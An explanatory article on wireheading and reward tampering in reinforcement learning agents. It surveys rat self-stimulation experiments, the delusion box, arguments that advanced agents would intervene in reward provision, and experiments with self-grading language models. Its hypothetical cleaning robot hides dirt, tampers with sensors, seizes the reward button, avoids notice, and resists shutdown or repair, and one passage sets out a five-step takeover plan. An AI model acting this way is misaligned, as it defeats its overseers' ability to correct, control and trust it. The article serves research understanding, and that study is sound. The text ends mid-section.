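# Wireheading in Reinforcement Learning Agents: Planning, Near-Term Reward and Other Goals

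## What wireheading is and what is in dispute

In artificial intelligence, wireheading occurs when a machine takes over its own reward signal, so that the reward no longer depends on the task its designers intended. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that it receives after it acts. The name suggests a wire in a brain, an image that goes back to experiments on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner began at McGill University in 1953.

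Olds's team found the effect by accident. According to his 1956 account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, they were aiming electrodes at a region of the midbrain that controls sleep, and one electrode missed. Nobody established for certain where it landed, but *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review of later research, says X-rays suggested a spot in or near the septal area of the forebrain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds at first gave brief shocks himself with a hand-held button, and noticed that the rat kept returning to wherever it had received the last one. He could soon steer it around a box by giving it a shock for each step in the right direction. He also starved it for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat ran to the point halfway down the right arm where it received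 the current, stopped there, and never reached the food.

Olds and Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves. They reported the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), and Olds gave the press rates in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958). Each step on a pedal sent up to half a second of current into the rat's brain. The pedal lay under the only opening in the box, so even with the current off, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, then five times an hour or fewer. With the current on, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and at one site in the midbrain it reached 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

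Retellings tend to exaggerate these results. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used analysis of wireheading in machines, describe the rats as "even forgetting to eat and sleep", but the 26-hour rat did sleep. The effect also depended heavily on where the electrode was placed. Of 76 electrodes that sampled the brain more or less at random, 36 made the rat come back for more, 11 made it keep away, and 29 did neither. Some rats reached a limit. One, with its electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day, and the same number when it had the whole day. To measure the strength of the drive, Olds made rats cross a grid that shocked their feet on the way to the next pedal. They put up with far more pain than hungry rats did for food, but stopped crossing when the shock became strong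 enough.

The rats in these experiments did no planning. Humans did the surgery, built the pedal and put it where a rat was bound to step on it, and the rat only had to press it again.

### The reinforcement learning loop

For example, a robot cleans an office while an overseer watches the floor through the robot's camera and presses a button whenever the floor looks cleaner. Each press puts a 1 into a cell of the robot's memory; otherwise the cell holds a 0.

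At each time step, the robot receives a *state* (the camera image, its position, its battery charge) and picks an *action*, such as sweeping, driving on or going back to the dock. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is the number in the cell, and a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, builds the whole subject on this loop.

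A single press counts for little. The quantity to maximize is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is usually called *myopic*. If a reward of 1 arrives at every step forever, the return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

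In the same building, the robot's best choice can change with the discount factor γ. Suppose it can sweep the hall now for a reward of 1, or drive for ten steps to a filthy kitchen for a reward of 3, and has time for only one of them. At γ = 0.9, the kitchen is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05, so going there is slightly better. At γ = 0.8, the kitchen is worth only 0.32, so the robot should sweep the hall. Murphy also interprets discounting as if there were a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that everything ends at the next one. Under this reading, a robot with γ = 0.9 behaves as if it had about ten steps left.

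Many tasks are divided into *episodes*. An episode might be the robot's night shift, which begins at the dock and ends in the morning, when the overseer resets it. The return is then the sum of the rewards from that shift alone, so a reward on Tuesday night adds nothing to Monday's return.

Since the return lies in the future, the robot has to estimate it. A *value function* gives, for each state, the return to expect from there on. The dock never pays anything, yet for a robot with a flat battery it has a high value, because a charged robot can go and earn. In their opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto liken rewards to pleasure and pain, and values to a more farsighted judgment of how well things are going. It is values that guide the choice of action. A common way to learn them, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate V after every step:

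V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the robot has left, s′ is the state it has reached, r is the reward it got on the way, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the robot's estimate for the dock is 2. It drives off, gets no reward, and arrives in a dirty corridor that it values at 5. With γ = 0.9, this step implies a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the dock, and with η = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 2.25. The estimates become useful after a few hundred thousand such updates.

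Reward enters this formula only as a number, r, with no record of where it came from. A reward of 1 changes the estimate by the same amount whether an overseer gave it after seeing a clean floor or a book fell on the button.

The agent described so far is *model-free*, which means it learns from experience which actions tend to bring reward. If it has never driven to the overseer's desk, it has no rewards from there to learn from. A *model-based* agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and uses those predictions to compare courses of action before trying any of them. Sutton and Barto call this *planning*. A robot that plans could in principle work out what reward it could get at the desk without ever having been there.

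### Sofa, lens, button, memory

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook chapter that sets up the loop, Sutton and Barto stipulate that the computation of reward lies outside the agent, because it defines the agent's task "and thus must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". They grant that in a real robot or animal the computation presumably happens inside the body. This makes no difference to the mathematics, but it matters for the cleaning robot, which can drive to the desk where the button sits and has the memory cell inside its own casing. The *reward channel* is the whole chain between the dirt and the reward number (lens, video link, overseer, button, wire, memory), and the robot might interfere at any link.

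The mildest thing the robot can do is hide the dirt from the camera. It can exploit a weak test by sweeping the dirt under the sofa. The camera still works as it should, and the overseer sees a tidy room and presses the button of her own accord, but the office is as dirty as before. The robot can also fool her by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, which breaks the instrument because the camera no longer shows the room.

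The robot can go further by driving to the desk, seizing the button and holding it down. Its reward then no longer depends on what the overseer sees or thinks, at least until she takes the button back or removes the robot's battery.

The robot might also find a way to write to its own memory and store a 1 in the reward cell at every step, or a much larger number if it fits. This is the closest analogue to the rat's electrode, which bypassed the eyes, mouth and stomach and directly stimulated the part of the brain where their signals end up. Ordinary software might allow something similar. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. A capable enough agent could perhaps use the bug to set its score directly.

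*Reward hacking* is the broad term for scoring well in a way nobody intended, and it covers all of these acts. *Reward tampering* is narrower because the agent has to interfere with the process that produces the reward, so the dirt under the sofa doesn't count. *Wireheading*, in its wide sense, is tampering in which the agent takes control of the channel for the sake of the reward. The motive matters because an agent can tamper for other reasons. For example, a robot that cuts the wire to the button so that no further training can change it has tampered with its reward, even though it will never get another press.

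| Act | Reward hacking | Reward tampering | Wireheading (wide sense) | In the terms of Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping dirt under the sofa | yes | no | no | gaming |
| Taping a photograph over the lens | yes | yes | yes | input tampering |
| Holding down the button | yes | yes | yes | reward function tampering |
| Overwriting the memory cell | yes | yes | yes | reward function tampering, "sometimes called wireheading" |

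The last column shows that authors disagree about which cases count as wireheading. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. In the first, the agent corrupts the information that goes into the reward function, as with the photograph. In the second, it corrupts the program that turns this information into a number, or the program's output. They call only the second kind wireheading, and they exclude feedback tampering, in which the agent meddles with the human judgments that train or update the reward function. If the overseer's presses served as training data for a program that later gives the reward, holding down the button would be feedback tampering in their usage, not wireheading.

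"Reward hacking" also has more than one meaning. Murphy introduces it as the result of a misspecified reward, in which the designer specified the wrong thing and the agent did it. That fits the sofa example well but not the memory cell, since the overseer's rule for pressing the button may have been sensible and the robot bypassed it. Everitt and colleagues use the term for unintended reward obtained for any reason, which covers both cases. These differences do little harm if readers know which sense an author means, but two people can disagree about whether a system "wireheaded" while agreeing on everything it did. The wide sense is the useful one for asking whether an agent would do such a thing at all, because a taped lens and a jammed button have the same effect on its return.

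### What is in dispute

Suppose the robot is clever enough for any of this. Would it? Much of the disagreement comes from running three questions together.

Sutton and Barto's statement that the agent's "sole objective" is to maximize total reward over the long run can be read in two ways. Taken literally, it means that the robot wants the number in the cell and cleans floors to get it, and there is a serious argument that such a robot takes the cell once it can. But the statement can also be read as describing what the designers want when they choose a learning algorithm. Although reward shaped the robot's policy, the robot may have ended up aiming at clean floors or the overseer's good opinion, and then it may have no interest in the cell.

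A robot that grabs the button while the overseer is in the room gets only a few presses before she switches it off. If its goal is reward and it can plan, it may do better to keep sweeping until nobody can take the button back. How long it would wait depends on the discount factor, whether the episode ends first, and the odds of a better chance. Such waiting is hard to detect by observation, because a robot that is waiting sweeps the floor just as well as one that doesn't aim to take the button.

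Whether an agent wireheads also depends on its other goals. Olds's rats crossed an electrified grid to get brain stimulation, but only up to some level of pain. A robot might likewise give some weight to reward and some to the people in the office, and leave the reward button alone if getting it meant hurting them. But its other goals would have to outweigh the value of controlling the button. For a robot with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that control, if it lasts, is worth a hundred presses.

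## The argument that a reward maximizer takes over its reward

The best-known arguments that a machine would wirehead all assume that it chooses actions to maximize its own future reward. They do not establish whether training ever produces such an agent.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the simplest form of the argument, using the example of a bear that people train by handing it fish. Once the bear is grown and realizes it can take the fish from their hands, it is unlikely to care what they want. This conclusion is easy to accept because everyone knows bears want fish. The formal versions specify more carefully what the agent believes and what it could lose.

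### The delusion box

In the standard textbook setup, the agent cannot tamper with the computation of its reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau removed that protection to see what would happen. They used idealized agents based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, which no real computer could run in full.

An agent of this kind doesn't know what world it is in. It considers every computer program that might be producing its observations, gives each one a prior probability, and drops those that contradict what it has seen. Then it takes the action with the highest value, according to two formulas:

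v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

v(h) = w(t, k) u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, a is the next action, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent gives to observing o after taking it. The utility u(h), between 0 and 1, measures how good the latest step was. The weight w(t, k) sets how much step k counts for an agent deciding at time t. The first formula averages over what the agent might see next. The second adds the utility of the current step to the value of the best action that can follow. Because each formula uses the other, the agent in effect searches through every future it thinks possible.

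Ring and Orseau then put a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's sensors. Every action now has two parts: something to do in the world and a small program that the box runs on each observation before the agent receives it. The program initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program. The world outside the box has no access to the program. For the cleaning robot, the box would be a lens that the robot could freely set to show whatever it chose, and the overseer would have no way to find out.

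They compared four agents that differ only in their utility and in which future steps they count.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Which steps count | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward, from 0 to 1 | the next m steps, all equally | yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | observations that show its goal achieved, once only | all, but each step of delay halves the value | yes, to fake those observations |
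| Prediction-seeking | guessing its next input correctly | the next m steps, all equally | yes, to make its input predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out possible worlds | only the step m steps ahead | not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument is a short calculation. Let P be the probability it gives to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. If it programs the box to deliver a reward of 1, it can expect at least P, even if it gets nothing whenever the box turns out not to exist. If it ignores the box, it can expect at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

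P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that averages 0.5 through honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. At an honest average of 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. These are upper limits because both assumptions favour honest work, and a real agent might switch much earlier. If the agent already earns the full reward of 1 through honest work, the threshold is 1, which P can never exceed, because the box cannot increase its reward.

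It might seem that the remedy is to give the agent a goal instead of a reward. But the goal-seeking agent in this model recognizes success by its observations, and the box can fake those. Suppose the shortest convincing fake takes 5 steps and the real job takes 15. By Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁵⁻¹⁵, or about one in a thousand, so a slight suspicion is enough. (An agent that judged its plans by what it now expects to happen to the office, rather than by what it will later observe, might have no use for a fake.)

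The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because the box can only show it what the agent itself put there. Made-up observations don't rule out any hypotheses about the real world, so the agent learns more by looking outside the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, it wouldn't be much use for a task like cleaning a floor unless it could learn something from the result.

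### Why it would try to survive

So far the agent has had nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. For comparison, they define a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

They then work through a simplified case. The reinforcement-learning agent's code is either the original or that of a "simpleton", which repeats one action forever and sets the box to output 0. While its code is intact, the best possible agent sets the box to output 1. Its reward is then 1 when its code is intact and 0 when it isn't, which is the same as the survival agent's utility. The two agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices. The floors no longer matter to such an agent, but the overseer does,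 because she might change its code.

The reinforcement-learning agent can also still see danger while using the box, because it only has to overwrite the reward, which is one part of its observation. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so using the box blinds them to danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might therefore look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, before using the box.

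They describe their claims as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems. The equivalence with the survival agent holds for an agent that already knows how its environment works. They think it reasonable to expect the same from an agent that has to learn, but they don't prove it. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the box exists.

### Two explanations of the same reward

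Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, try to explain where such a belief would come from. Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. Cohen and Hutter also described this example for a general audience in The Conversation.

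After some experience, the agent can explain its rewards in two ways. The reward might be the number on the display, as the designers intended, or the number that reaches the camera. Cohen and colleagues call the first explanation the distal model and the second the proximal model. As long as nothing comes between the display and the camera, both models predict the same rewards, so an agent that initially gives the proximal model a probability of 1% will still give it 1% after a million ordinary steps.

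The designers can't correct this by sending more reward. If they send a large reward to tell the agent that the world is in good shape, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute this conclusion.

However, the agent can test the distal model by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera while the display reads, say, 0.6. The reward will be 1, because the number reaches the agent through the camera. This shows that the distal model is wrong, and from then on the agent tries to maximize the number the camera records.

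Whether the test is worth running depends on how many steps the agent has left. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work, gives up one step's reward to run the test, and assigns the proximal model a probability of 1%. If that model is right, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 at every later step. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004, per remaining step, which exceeds the 0.6 lost to the test once more than 150 steps remain. With ten steps left, the agent would do better to keep working.

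### The six assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions. Four of them give the agent a reason to intervene:

- It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal model.
- It can test the difference cheaply.

The other two are about whether it would succeed. One is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument could rule out. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any contest that can be won, including one with people over control of the reward.

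Critics have attacked the assumption about hypotheses the most. They accept that an advanced agent could work out where its reward comes from, but they doubt that it would care. One critic gave the example of a monk who can predict that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but who declines them because they would change what he pursues. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it must find out what produces a good score and then pursue that, which he regards as deliberate reward-seeking whatever the agent's deeper motive. He grants that an agent that only plays chess could collect plenty of reward just by trying to win.

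Cohen's reply seems right about the games but is less convincing about the wiring that delivers the reward. An agent can learn to work out what scores points in every new game without considering what happens to the points afterwards. Cohen expects the agent to try a habit that works so well in games elsewhere too. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how learning generalizes, which the formal argument doesn't establish.

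The assumption about bias is doubtful for agents that live in small worlds. If an agent has only ever seen chessboards, the simplest account of its experience is that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward. The proximal account also requires a planet, a computer that simulates the games, and a memory cell that records who won. An agent that prefers simple explanations may give this account almost no weight. Cohen accepts the example, but he expects most economically useful agents to work in the real world and to start with a detailed model of it that already includes cameras and memory cells. He adds that an agent that dismissed reasonable hypotheses without evidence would be dogmatic and probably bad at other things too. This is a good answer for an office robot but a much weaker one for a program that only plays chess.

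Developers can also design agents so that one of the argument's assumptions fails. Cohen and colleagues discuss several such approaches and their concerns about them. An agent that imitates people, or that picks at random from the better actions a trusted policy might take (*quantilization*), doesn't seek information as a perfectly rational planner would. Many developers already train their systems to stay close to human behaviour. Cohen expects this to become much less useful once reinforcement learning generally outperforms humans, which would give developers a reason to stop.

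The argument assumes that the agent gives up little reward by running the test, compared with what it can gain from the result. Myopia undermines this assumption, because an agent with a short horizon has little time to use what it learns. The agent might also lose a lot of reward if the overseer is watching and reacts badly to a robot that holds paper in front of its camera. Cohen replies that the agent can choose from a vast number of possible tests, so anyone who claims that all of them would lose too much reward has to show why. That is fair if the agent may try anything, but designers who have tightly restricted its actions may be able to show that no worthwhile test is left.

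Physical containment can undermine the assumption that intervention is possible. Cohen has designed a system in which the agent and its human operator stay sealed in a room until the episode ends. Any attempt to open the room ends the episode, so the agent should have no way to reach the outside world in time to affect its reward. He doubts that many developers would accept the inconvenience unless regulation forced them to.

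### The Lebowski theorem

According to a popular view, a machine that has taken over its reward and set it to 1 at every step has nothing left to gain and does nothing more, so wireheading makes it useless but harmless.

The best-known statement of this view is the "Lebowski theorem", named after the film *The Big Lebowski*. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach wrote in a tongue-in-cheek tweet that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Jason Kottke quoted the tweet in a blog post, *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. The tweet dates from April 2018 at the latest, because Handelman (2018) had copied it from Kottke by then. Kottke presents it as a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. On Bach's view, such an AI would find it easier to stop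 caring about paperclips.

The wording seems to be Bach's, but the idea is older. In an update, Kottke quotes Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a fictional history of computing describes a "law of least resistance". A dull machine does what people tell it to do, but a clever one does a task only if that is easier than getting out of it. Some of Lem's machines pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace. The passage doesn't mention machines seizing a reward signal, so that part of the theorem is Bach's.

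Nobody has proved the theorem, despite its name, and it is probably false for a reward maximizer. Ring and Orseau's value formula does not count effort, so a hard task is worse than an easy one only if it takes longer, is riskier or yields less reward. Their goal-seeking agent comes closest to Bach's description. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal, so it prefers faking the goal quickly to achieving it slowly. It can also reach its goal only once and has nothing left to protect afterwards, whereas an agent that receives a reward at every step can still lose future rewards.

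### Would it stop?

In one small simulation, an agent does lose interest in everything once it controls its reward. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) places an agent modelled on AIXI in a maze of tiles. One tile dispenses ordinary rewards. Another lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every reward becomes the largest whole number the software can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent searches for the dispenser until the second tile comes within its planning horizon of six steps, and then goes straight to that tile. After that, every action is equally rewarding and the agent never does anything useful again. But Aslanides designed the demonstration to show why an agent would wirehead, and it includes no overseer who might repair the sensors, so the agent has no reason to guard its reward.

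An online essay argued more carefully that the agent would stop acting even in a world where people could interfere. Its author distinguished between overwriting the reward and overwriting the calculation of the return. An agent that fixes its reward cell at 1 can still foresee that someone might repair the cell or shut the agent down, which would lower its return. But if it replaces the whole calculation of the return with MAXINT, the largest integer the machine can store, nothing it foresees can lower the result. The author expected a capable agent to choose the second option and then do nothing further.

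A commenter objected that the agent could never be completely certain its plan would work, so it might use every computer in the world to become more certain. The author answered that once the return is constant, the agent's certainty no longer affects it. To make the return constant, the agent would have to destroy its own ability to predict and plan.

The author has a point that after the change, the program rates all futures equally and so has no reason to defend itself. Before the change, however, it still compares plans, and it might first secure the building or build a second machine to stand guard. It also isn't clear that the agent would make the change. The number it calculates is only an estimate of the return, and overwriting it brings no reward. An agent that maximizes the rewards themselves could predict that it would sit idle after the change while the overseer unplugged it,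 so it would do better to fix the cell and keep its ability to plan. MAXINT is the better choice only for an agent that judges a plan by what its altered program will report.

Cohen and Hutter therefore argue in The Conversation that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that its camera sees a 1 forever. It could always use more energy to protect the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* states that this would leave people with no energy for things like growing food.

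The value of each extra layer of protection shrinks quickly. Suppose an agent cares about the next 1,000 steps and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of its reward channel at each one. Its chance of keeping control throughout is 37%. Cutting the risk to 1 in 10,000 raises this to 90%, and cutting it to 1 in 100,000 raises it to 99%. The next tenfold cut adds less than one percentage point. A pure reward maximizer would still make that cut if doing so had no downside, because it has no other use for the energy.

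But seizing the building's power supply may provoke people who would otherwise have left the robot alone. Ring and Orseau also show that a survival agent can be very timid. In one of their examples, an action deletes the agent for a single step, and after enough bad experience the agent never tries that action again, even if the action has since become safe. How far an agent would go to fortify itself therefore depends heavily on whether it would win a contest with people. If it would probably lose, taking more resources makes its reward less secure.

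Most of the MAXINT essay was later withdrawn, because of *Reward is not the optimization target* rather than the commenter's objection. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that aim at reward. If that is correct, a trained robot may not want the number at all, in which case the question of whether it would stop or build a fortress doesn't arise. In September 2023, however, a note on that essay limited its claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly according to the rewards it receives. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent is model-based, so the narrowed claim doesn't cover it.

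## When hijacking needs a plan and when it does not

Ring and Orseau's agents could find the delusion box by planning, but a model-free agent has to stumble on a way to take over its reward. Its chance of doing so depends on the obstacles between it and the reward channel.

### Five steps to a guarded button

Suppose the cleaning robot's overseer has become careful. She keeps the button in a locked desk drawer, reads a log of the presses every morning, and can take out the robot's battery. To get lasting control of the button, the robot has to do five things in order:

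1. Know that the channel exists. The robot must work out that its reward comes from a button and not directly from clean floors, even though ordinary nights of sweeping fit both explanations.
2. Find a place where it can reach the channel. It must know that the button is in the desk and that pressing it changes the number in its memory.
3. Gain access. It must know where the overseer keeps the key, and predict when the room will be empty and whether its arm can turn the lock.
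4. Avoid notice. It must predict what the overseer will see and what she will conclude. If the log shows a press every second while the floors get dirtier, she will look in the drawer.
5. Prevent repair or shutdown. It must foresee that she might cut the wire, reinstall its software or take out the battery, and have an answer to each, because a reward maximizer that loses the button loses its later reward too.

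To find the right place to interfere, an agent needs to know how its reward is calculated as well as having a map of its surroundings. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) identifies six possible targets inside such an agent: the reward number, the program that calculates it, the sensor reading, the program that produces the reading, the agent's belief about the world, and the routine that updates the belief. The target worth attacking depends on how the designers calculate the reward. If the reward depends on the camera image, a fake image works. If it depends on what the robot believes about the floor, covering the lens may achieve nothing, because the robot still believes the dirt is there and would have to overwrite that belief.

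The lock stays the same however often the robot tries it, but the overseer may move the button to another building after one failed attempt. The robot therefore has to predict her reactions, since it may not get a second chance to learn them.

### What trial and error can find

Suppose getting into the drawer takes ten steps, the robot has four possible actions at each step, and only one sequence works. A random attempt has a 1 in 4¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, chance of succeeding. At one attempt per night, the robot would need about 2,900 years on average.

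Researchers call this kind of problem a combination lock. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, random actions give the agent no information about the right sequence unless all of them are right. As long as every value estimate is 0 and no reward arrives, the update η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] is also 0, so a robot that gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong learns no more than one that fails at the first step. If a small reward followed each correct step, the robot could find the steps one at a time, in at most four tries each, or forty in all.

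It is even harder if the steps reduce the agent's reward, as they do for a robot that could be sweeping instead. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, describe a diver who must move right N times in a row to reach a chest. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the chest is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb. A diver who moves at random needs 2ᴺ dives on average, which for N = 50 is about 1.1 quadrillion (the paper has "quintillion", apparently a slip). A diver who only follows the best current estimate never reaches the chest, because it is worth nothing on average and the moves to reach it are penalized.

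But suppose the diver knows the layout and only has to learn which of two controls moves her right at each position. By heading right whenever she knows how, she reaches the chest within 50 dives, and in about 25 on average. She has to accept some dives that bring no reward for the sake of what they let her try later.

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that only one sequence opens the drawer and that the robot has learned none of it. If a thousand sequences open the drawer, a random attempt succeeds about once in a thousand times. If the robot already drives to the desk because the carpet there is dirty, and this covers the first six steps, a random attempt at the other four succeeds once in 256 times. Developers also routinely train algorithms on millions to trillions of simulated episodes, as Osband and colleagues note, so a robot trained in simulation might well find a ten-step sequence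 by luck. With twenty steps, however, it would need 1.1 trillion attempts on average.

In one test world in *Curious Explorer* (2021), one of four actions moves the agent a step forward along a chain and the other three move it a step back. Even though each mistake sets the agent back only one step, the probability of reaching the end still shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain.

*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) reports experiments on a noisy version of the combination lock. PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, never collected the reward on the longer locks. With an added bonus for unfamiliar observations, it succeeded after many episodes. A method with a separate exploration phase reached the best possible reward at every length in most of its five runs. Exploration can therefore partly replace planning. A designer who rewards a robot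 for exploring the office also makes it more likely to open the drawer.

### Planning the route instead

A robot with a good model of the building can try the million sequences in simulation. Each failure then takes computing time instead of a night, and the overseer sees none of them. The robot can also work backwards from the button to the drawer, the key, and then the hook by the door, which leaves far fewer sequences to check.

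Majha and colleagues tested planning agents in an extended version of the AIXIJS maze, on grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 tiles. Depending on the experiment, a special tile replaced the reward, rewrote the reward function or faked the agent's observations. Agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead used it consistently. However, the agents knew from the start where every tile was except the reward dispenser, so the experiments don't show whether a planner could learn the layout itself.

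A language model gets much of its knowledge of the world from *pretraining*, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. Before it receives any reward, it has processed descriptions of locks, office hours, log files, reinforcement learning and how people react when they discover a theft. It may therefore be able to write out all five steps of a takeover without having tried any of them. Pretraining largely removes the need to find the plan by trial and error, but it doesn't give the model a reason to carry it out.

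A participant in *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Numenta, argues that a brain-like system that merely knows wireheading would feel good has only a weak drive towards it, which concern for its family, for example, could outweigh. After a single try, the participant argues, the system learns to value the thought of doing it again. The participant bases this argument on an analogy with human addiction and offers no experiment. The participant also predicts that a "baby" AI with easy access to its reward channel would try wireheading immediately and then do nothing else.

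### When one action is enough

The rats in the 1954 experiment needed only one action, stepping on a pedal, to raise their reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls Ring and Orseau's delusion box a precise analogy to that experiment, because in both cases the agent's own action raises its reward.

Suppose the overseer leaves the button on the corridor floor, one step from the robot. A random move now hits it one time in four, and the reward arrives immediately. The update rule raises the estimate for that spot, so the robot returns to it more often without needing to know what a button is.

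By the same calculation, the intended task can be harder than the hack. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four pieces of dirt. The robot could pick up dirt and carry it to a bin, or use one action to cover it with a rug and hide it from the sensor. Hiding the dirt is reward hacking but not tampering, like the dirt under the sofa. After 500 episodes, a model-free learner scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but had delivered nothing to the bin.

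Even this learner did not find either option through random exploration within a practical amount of training, so Osei added small rewards for approaching the dirt and for approaching the bin while carrying dirt. A penalty for hiding or abandoning dirt stopped the hiding, but Osei also had to supply demonstrations of proper cleaning because the robot was unlikely to discover the full sequence by itself. With the penalty and demonstrations, the robot delivered two of the four pieces. Osei used a single layout, so the result may not carry over to others.

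### Language models that grade themselves

If an agent can set its reward to the maximum at any time with a single action, it does better by hijacking, however patient it is. Africa and Ting (2026) prove this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Suppose the hijacking action always gives a reward of 1, and honest actions give at most c, which is below 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that hijacks at every step gets 1/(1 − γ). One that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible gets at most c + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − c for any discount factor, so even a myopic agent does better by hijacking.

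The experiments used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarized news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, a simple model-free algorithm that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In the *Control* condition, the reward was an external grade. In the *Honest* condition, the model also graded its own answer, but this grade had no effect on the reward. In the *Selfgrade* condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

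On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. The self-grade exceeded the true score by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and by about 0.55 under Honest, where inflating it brought no reward. Tying reward to the self-grade therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. Accuracy here meant word overlap with a reference summary, which can be low even for good summaries, so some of the 0.55 may come from the measure rather than from overconfidence. The effect was smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong. On film reviews, the grades under Selfgrade were about 0.20 too high, and Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

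Africa and Ting interpret the results as wireheading, and in the wide sense they are, although the experimenters gave the models control of the channel. The models didn't have to plan, or even to know that the grade was their reward. REINFORCE strengthened whatever they wrote before a high reward, and a high grade always came with a high reward. The experiment is good evidence that an open channel corrupts training, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do to obtain a channel it doesn't already control.

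### Capture that costs the agent reward

An agent might also keep taking an easy reward when it would earn more by leaving it alone. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for this effect in the video game Snake, drawing on Redish's model of addiction. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the correction to the value estimates shrinks to 0 as they become accurate. Redish assumed that drugs such as cocaine cause a surge of dopamine that no estimate can cancel, so the learner keeps raising the value of whatever leads to the drug.

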